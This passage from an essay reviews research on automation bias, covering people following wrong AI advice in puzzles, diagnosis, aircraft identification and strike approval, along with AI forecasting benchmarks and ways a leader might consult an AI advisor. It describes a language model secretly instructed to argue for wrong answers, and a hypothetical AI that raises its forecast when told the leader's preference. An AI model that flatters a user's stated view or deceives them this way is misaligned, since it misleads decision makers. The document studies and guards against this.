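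The motivated group still accepted 58% of the wrong advice, and the chatbot no longer helped them overall, since people who do well on their own have less to gain from an unreliable advisor. Without the chatbot, 64% of them answered a single question correctly, and with a chatbot that was right half the time they averaged 63%. The control group's accuracy rose from 42% to 50% with the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which one helped. The distinction matters in a crisis, because a head of government has a far stronger incentive than 20 cents but almost never learns quickly whether the last piece of advice was right.

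People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to follow them.

### Physicians

Physicians are a better guide to how professionals behave, since they know their subject and are used to weighing evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

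*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, compares physicians who received only sound advice from ChatGPT with physicians who received some flawed advice. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The first group chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time and the second 76.1%, a difference of 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, so if the groups did equally well on the other half, flawed advice lowered accuracy by about 37 points on the cases it affected.

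This trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with the flawed advice than they would have with none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the no-AI baseline.

Physicians can also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians trained in family, internal or emergency medicine worked through up to six cases in an hour. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who could use it gained little of its potential benefit. They may have asked it the wrong questions or rejected its answers.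 The Pakistani physicians received prepared recommendations, which were easier to follow whether right or wrong.

The largest effect came from a system that didn't converse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced, so long experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

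Acting on bad advice may produce evidence that seems to support it. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them. Someone who treats one group more often will usually see more recoveries in it, even if the drug works equally well for everyone. The physicians' attitudes to AI made no difference, unlike in the puzzle experiments. A government that reinforces a border because an AI predicts an attack there could make a similar mistake, since it will collect more reports from that border.

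### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to military advice. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Reliance on the AI followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

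Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had been to university. Across all trials, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

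The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the advisor had been tested. They switched almost twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested as when they described it as "still undergoing testing". The description made little difference to how often the public switched. Neither group responded very differently to an AI than to a human analyst.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's military and AI training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they acknowledge that their study can't prove it. The cadets had volunteered for a small course credit, and they took part three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. They were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers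 accounted for practice scores, but members of the public who were guessing had good reason to take the AI's advice.

Kahn and colleagues probably overstate how much more often people rejected right advice (44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public) than accepted wrong advice. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they report 1,592 such trials for the public, which is about the number of easy rounds in which the public saw any AI recommendation (702 × 5 × 0.45 ≈ 1,580). The count therefore seems to include people who agreed with the AI from the start. Since the researchers defined following advice as switching to it, someone who was already right would count as having rejected right advice. The rates for wrong advice would also be too low, because nobody can switch to an answer they have already given.

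### Approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to a real military decision. The researchers built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

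The experiments compared two sources of advice, so they show that soldiers trusted the AI less than a person, but not that they trusted it too little. Suppose soldiers approve 80% of the strikes that an officer recommends and 70% of those that an AI recommends. If only half the strikes are justified, soldiers trust both the officer and the AI too much.

The result for explanations has the same limitation. According to the abstract, explanatory features led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations, and they clearly made soldiers more willing to accept its advice, which is an improvement if the advice is good. In the factual quiz with the fictional model Theta, explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The review that describes the 223 health professionals likewise concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can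 increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Soldiers may also ignore an AI without being averse to it. In the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices*, researchers observed participants making decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. The findings suggest that people may sometimes give an AI's information no weight at all, contrary to what most researchers in the field assume.

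### What senior officers say

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The American military draws its generals and admirals from these officers, most of whom were between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology that the Army might use in a large war and rated how much they would trust it. The descriptions varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept and how many civilians died.

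On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise AI systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it. Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that military personnel defer uncritically to machines.

The survey shows that officers have sensible criteria for trusting AI, but it does not show that they apply them when an AI advises them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians' attitudes did not predict whether wrong advice would sway them. The officers judged technologies such as AI-equipped ground vehicles and aircraft, so their ratings may not carry over to a chatbot that recommends a blockade, although Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions.

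### Why the results seem to conflict

Part of the conflict comes from how researchers count. The table shows how many right answers people lost per 100 when the advice was wrong.

| People | Task | What the researchers compared with | Right answers lost per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory participants | Reasoning puzzles | Having no chatbot | 14 overall, about 27 where they consulted it |
| Physicians in Pakistan | Diagnosis | Right advice | About 37 |
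| Radiologists | Rating mammograms | Right advice | 37 (most experienced) to 60 (least) |
| Young members of the public | Identifying aircraft | Their own first answer | 18 |
| West Point cadets | Identifying aircraft | Their own first answer | 8 |

The medical figures look worse partly because they compare wrong advice with right advice, which itself makes people more accurate. Measured the same way, the puzzle solvers lost about 40 points of accuracy. Compared with their unaided performance, they lost 27 points where they consulted the chatbot, which is much closer to the public's 18 than the headline figure of 80% suggests. The cadets still did best, even though they had more right answers to lose.

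The aircraft experiments also made people commit to an answer before they saw any advice. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with a wrong AI adopted its answer about 20% of the time, close to the public's 18% in the aircraft task. The puzzle solvers could ask the chatbot first, and many may never have formed a view of their own. A prime minister who opens a chatbot before thinking about the problem is more like them.

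People can over-trust AI advice without conversing with the AI. The radiologists saw only a rating, yet they lost more accuracy than anyone else in the table. Conversation may add to the danger. Shaw says in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that a human expert knows one field, whereas an AI speaks confidently about all of them and rarely says that a subject is outside its area.

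How easily people can check the advice probably matters more. In the easy aircraft rounds, participants could see all three features and had a guide to compare them with, whereas reading a mammogram takes years of training. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Strategic advice is harder to verify than advice on any of these tasks, so on this evidence a leader would be more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

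Shereshevsky suggests that high stakes make people reluctant to rely on machines. This fits the stronger aversion to strikes with heavy collateral damage, but physicians followed flawed advice even though they also make life-and-death decisions. No real patient or civilian was at risk in either case. The difference may depend on what the AI recommends. A soldier who rejects a strike avoids killing people on an AI's advice, and Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction. If this explains the difference, leaders might resist wrong advice to wait much less than wrong advice to attack.

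Training could also explain some of the difference, but the evidence is mixed. The cadets did better than the public, but 20 hours of AI training didn't stop the Pakistani physicians from following bad advice. That trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. Skill at the task itself seems to offer more protection, judging by the radiologists' results. The National Intelligence University (2023), which trains American intelligence officers, reports that experienced professionals were more accurate when AI recommendations came with better explanations, though they engaged reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

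People also become less watchful when a machine is nearly always right. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate advisor can still do less harm. If people accept half the errors of an advisor that is wrong 20% of the time, they accept 10 errors in every 100 answers. If they accept 90% of the errors of one that is wrong 3% of the time, they accept only 2.7 in every 100, though one of those errors could concern a nuclear alert.

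People may behave differently when researchers are watching. A commenter on Schneier's blog made this point about the Israeli experiments, citing reports of 20-second checks on Lavender's targets in Gaza. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says such hurried checks probably resulted from a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and fatigue. An experiment with a few scenarios reproduces little of that pressure. But Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about Lavender were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the level of confidence in a target that commanders had decided to accept. If so, the commanders' rules were more at fault than the officers' attention.

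No published study appears to have tested how national leaders use an AI advisor in a crisis. The puzzle experiments come closest to how a leader would use one, because participants could ask whenever they liked, including before they had an answer of their own. Nobody has yet combined that freedom with the more relevant people and decisions of the military experiments, where participants received a narrow recommendation about an aircraft or a strike.

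## What could make over-trust less likely with an AI advisor?

An AI advisor's flexibility could protect leaders as well as mislead them, although researchers have tested each of the protections described here and found them weaker than they look. A Politburo member who received RYAN's score of 45 could not ask the program what assumptions the score relied on, or what would raise it to 60. Nobody could check how well the program forecast nuclear attacks either, because there had been none. A leader can ask an AI advisor to state its assumptions and argue the opposite case, tell it what to consider, and look up how well similar systems forecast. Most users have also heard that chatbots make things up, so they might be more careful than people who mistook a score for a measurement.

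### Asking it questions

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a prediction from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A control group saw only the prediction. Other groups could also use a dashboard or a chatbot, which showed the facts that mattered most to the prediction and the smallest change to the applicant's profile that would have reversed it. One group could ask a language model any question, and it answered using the same tools.

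A careful leader would ask questions like these, but being able to ask them made over-reliance worse. When people had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 57% of the time in the control group, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the language model. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62% in the control group, 63% with the language model) because people who got explanations also accepted somewhat more of the right advice. He and colleagues think the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. Those who talked to the language model were the worst at identifying the facts behind the AI's predictions.

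Questioning an AI advisor does sometimes help people avoid its mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who questioned a language model were less accurate than the model alone. But in 72 cases they reached the right answer even though the model's first guess was wrong, sometimes by getting relevant information out of it.

Better evidence supports hearing the opposite case. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about Covid-19. Participants recorded an answer and their confidence in it, then questioned either one AI arguing for a randomly chosen side or two AIs arguing for opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with two AIs and fell from 61% to 60% with one. When the single AI argued against a participant's first answer, accuracy fell from 63% to 59%, and half of those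 who had been right gave up their answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found much the same with claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. People who read two opposing arguments improved from 41% to 58% correct, while those who got a single AI's argument did not improve.

The design of both experiments favours debate, because one debater was always right while the single AI was wrong half the time. A leader whose advisor is right 90% of the time would do better to follow it than to hear both sides and be right 70% of the time. Asking an AI advisor to argue the opposite case is most useful when nobody knows how reliable it is, as in most crises.

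AI counter-arguments also carry a risk, because an AI can argue well for a bad position. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that AI counter-arguments could reverse people's judgements even on moral dilemmas with no correct answer. Reversals were more common when people were unsure or found the question hard.

An AI can also argue the other side in a meeting. In interviews for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said an AI devil's advocate had made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another doubted it was worth the effort if the decision stayed the same.

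### Scoring its forecasts

RYAN was built around one event, which never happened. A general-purpose model can forecast thousands of elections, prices and ceasefires, and many of the results arrive within weeks. The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

- A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
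- A forecast of 80% for an event that doesn't happen scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The measure penalises false confidence. Of the two earlier advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the one who always claims to be 70% sure averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The one who always claims to be 95% sure averages 0.27, which is worse than saying 50% every time. By the same measure, participants in Rahman's experiment scored 0.231 after questioning two opposed AIs and 0.335 after questioning one, so the second group would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

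The main public test of AI forecasting is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data, as Epoch AI points out. It compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists 2024 Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the public and 0.136 for the best language model.

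In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) gives scores on a newer index, where always guessing 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI system 68.8, the public 62.8 and ordinary language models a little over 61.

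Direct contests between people and AI systems are also close. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a margin that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 the margin was 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament, though de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

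The ForecastBench comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, has an interest in the result. It argues in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far lean towards short horizons and automatically generated questions about data series.

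Other questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price. A leader planning a secret operation has no market price to start from.

Specialised systems also get the best scores. The leading one breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. A prime minister who types a question into an ordinary chatbot probably gets something closer to the 61. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary models are only about six months behind, so this gap may soon close.

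### From common events to rare crises

A forecaster can earn a good average score while completely failing to predict rare events. Suppose an attack comes in one week out of 100. A forecaster who says 0% every week never warns of the attack, but has an average Brier score of 0.01. The newer index appears to be 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), which would give this forecaster 90 points, far more than a superforecaster gets. A much more useful forecaster, who says 50% in the week of the attack and 2% in the others, averages 0.003, only 0.007 better. That difference is tiny compared with the differences on ordinary questions, and measuring it reliably would require data from many attacks.

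Leaders also need to know what will happen if they act. Alexander reports that about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute is preparing a new test.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. An advisor might correctly say that war is more likely if there is a blockade, simply because governments tend to impose blockades when war is already close. The leader needs to know whether the blockade itself would make war more likely. History can't be rerun to find out, so researchers at the institute are using a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position and change one thing.

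Forecasters do worst where the past is a poor guide. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. His example is from summer 2026, when they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. Underestimating progress every year is harder to explain by chance than a single miss, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20.

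A forecasting record is more useful for ruling out AI advisors than for choosing one to trust in a war. If an AI is badly calibrated on elections, its users have good reason to doubt its probabilities in a crisis. Users could not check earlier warning models this way.

A leader who asks a machine for a forecast also loses the benefit of working it out. Harford compares this to having an AI write an essay, where the writer skips the thinking as well as the typing.

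### Steering it

Anyone can add a sentence to a question for a language model, whereas changing an epidemic simulation takes a specialist. Elbaum and Panter (2025) measured how much two simple changes could restrain a model in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In their war game, one language model played eight countries for 14 days. Each country chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for steps such as starting peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran the game ten times for each setting.

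One change was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The other was to add fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
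| Added request to weigh goals against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Added request to think through de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the last request, nuclear actions fell to zero. There were few to begin with, at 0.08 per country per game, or about six across all ten games.

Lowering a model's temperature makes it choose its most likely option more often, and that option is not always the cautious one. If a choice between two options depended on a single fragment of text, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would square each option's probability and rescale the results. An option with a 10% chance would fall to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or about 1%, but one with a 60% chance would rise to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. This suppresses rare, extreme choices, but it makes a model that already favours an attack recommend it more consistently.

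Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence comes from one small model playing the role of countries, not advising a leader. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave in to every demand could have scored well.

The result also shows how easily a user can change a model's recommendations. Nobody in this study tried asking for boldness, but a leader who wanted an attack could write 50 words asking for it just as quickly. Changing RYAN's score would have required altering its weights or data, which other people might have noticed. With an AI advisor, a leader can reword a question in private and show the cabinet only the last answer. A government could reduce this risk by agreeing on standard instructions before a crisis and keeping every version of the question.

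### Warnings and experience of errors

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad advisor. Psychology students answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a language model secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer. The researchers warned the students that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student.

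The table shows how many students adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation. Only some of the students had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation.

| Students | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, given feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Sure of their answer and right, given feedback | 67% | 21% |
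| Sure of their answer and right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the students more cautious. Every student received the warning, so the experiments can't show whether it helped a little, but it was clearly not enough. Feedback helped, but 61% of the unsure students who had seen the model fail four times still took its answer, compared with about 40% who would have switched by guessing.

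Seeing an advisor make errors seems to lower people's trust in all its advice, right or wrong. Among the unsure students who received feedback, the model was about as persuasive in the fifth conversation when it argued for a wrong answer (82%) as when it argued for a right one (76%). Students were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in their first conversation, which was about a question they had felt confident on. Knowing something about the subject probably helps people reject bad advice more selectively than a general suspicion of AI does.

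If the advisor is good, general suspicion loses more right answers than it gains. In the 90/60 example, a warning that made the user accept 10 percentage points less of both the right and the wrong advice would lose 3.6 right answers in 100 and gain 0.6. The warning would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did far more harm than rejecting right advice.

More specific signals may work better. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people agree with it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend small obstacles, such as an extra click before a user can act on an answer. They also expect errors to become harder to spot as models improve, which would leave users with fewer mistakes to learn from.

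Talking to the model also made the students easier to mislead. Among those who were sure of a correct answer, 42% gave it up after the conversation, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message stating the wrong answer. The one-line message is closer to what earlier crisis decision models produce.

Real crises rarely provide such feedback, so leaders and officials could get it beforehand by practising with the same AI advisor on questions with known answers, including some it gets wrong.

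### A worked consultation

Suppose a prime minister is inclined to blockade a port. Before she consults the AI advisor, she writes down that the blockade has a 70% chance, in her view, of making the adversary withdraw within a month. She also writes that she will order it only if the chance is above 60%, and gives a copy to her chief of staff.

She then tells the AI her view and asks for the strongest case against it, including the premises that case depends on and the facts that would change its conclusion. The AI answers that the adversary could replace most of the lost supplies by rail. She checks this with her intelligence staff instead of asking the AI whether it is sure. They report that the railway can carry only a third of what the port handles.

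Next, an aide who does not know her view starts a new conversation, describes the crisis neutrally and asks for the probability that a blockade would work. Five runs give 40%, 45%, 50%, 50% and 55%, an average of 48%. When the aide adds a sentence saying that the prime minister favours the blockade, five more runs average 66%. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tests models with a similar pair of questions, one plain and one with the user's guess added.

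The prime minister now has her own estimate of 70% and two averages from the AI, 48% when asked neutrally and 66% when told her preference. The 18-point gap between the AI's averages comes from her stated preference, so she sets the 66% aside. The aide then gives the AI the correct railway figure and asks the neutral question again to understand the gap between 70% and 48%. The average rises to 55%, so the railway explains only part of the disagreement. She asks her naval and diplomatic advisers about the rest. She could also consult another company's model or have the AI write an explicit model of the blockade, with the limits already described.

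| Step | What it guards against | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement and a probability first | Taking over the AI's view before forming one | Indirect. People who answered first often resisted wrong advice, but many of Jones's students did not |
| Ask for the best case against it | Overlooked objections | Good for two opposed AIs. In Rahman's experiment, one AI arguing against the user made people slightly less accurate |
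| Check the premises with someone else | Convincing errors | Indirect. Outside feedback reduced reliance on a bad advisor |
| Ask again in neutral wording | Sycophancy and slanted questions | Wording changes models' answers, but nobody has shown that this step improves decisions |
| Compare the answers and trace the difference | Choosing the most welcome answer | None found |

Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. It takes perhaps an hour, which is too long for a missile alert. A determined leader could go through every step and still act on the 66%, but her chief of staff has a copy of what she wrote at the start and could ask why she is now disregarding the neutral answer.
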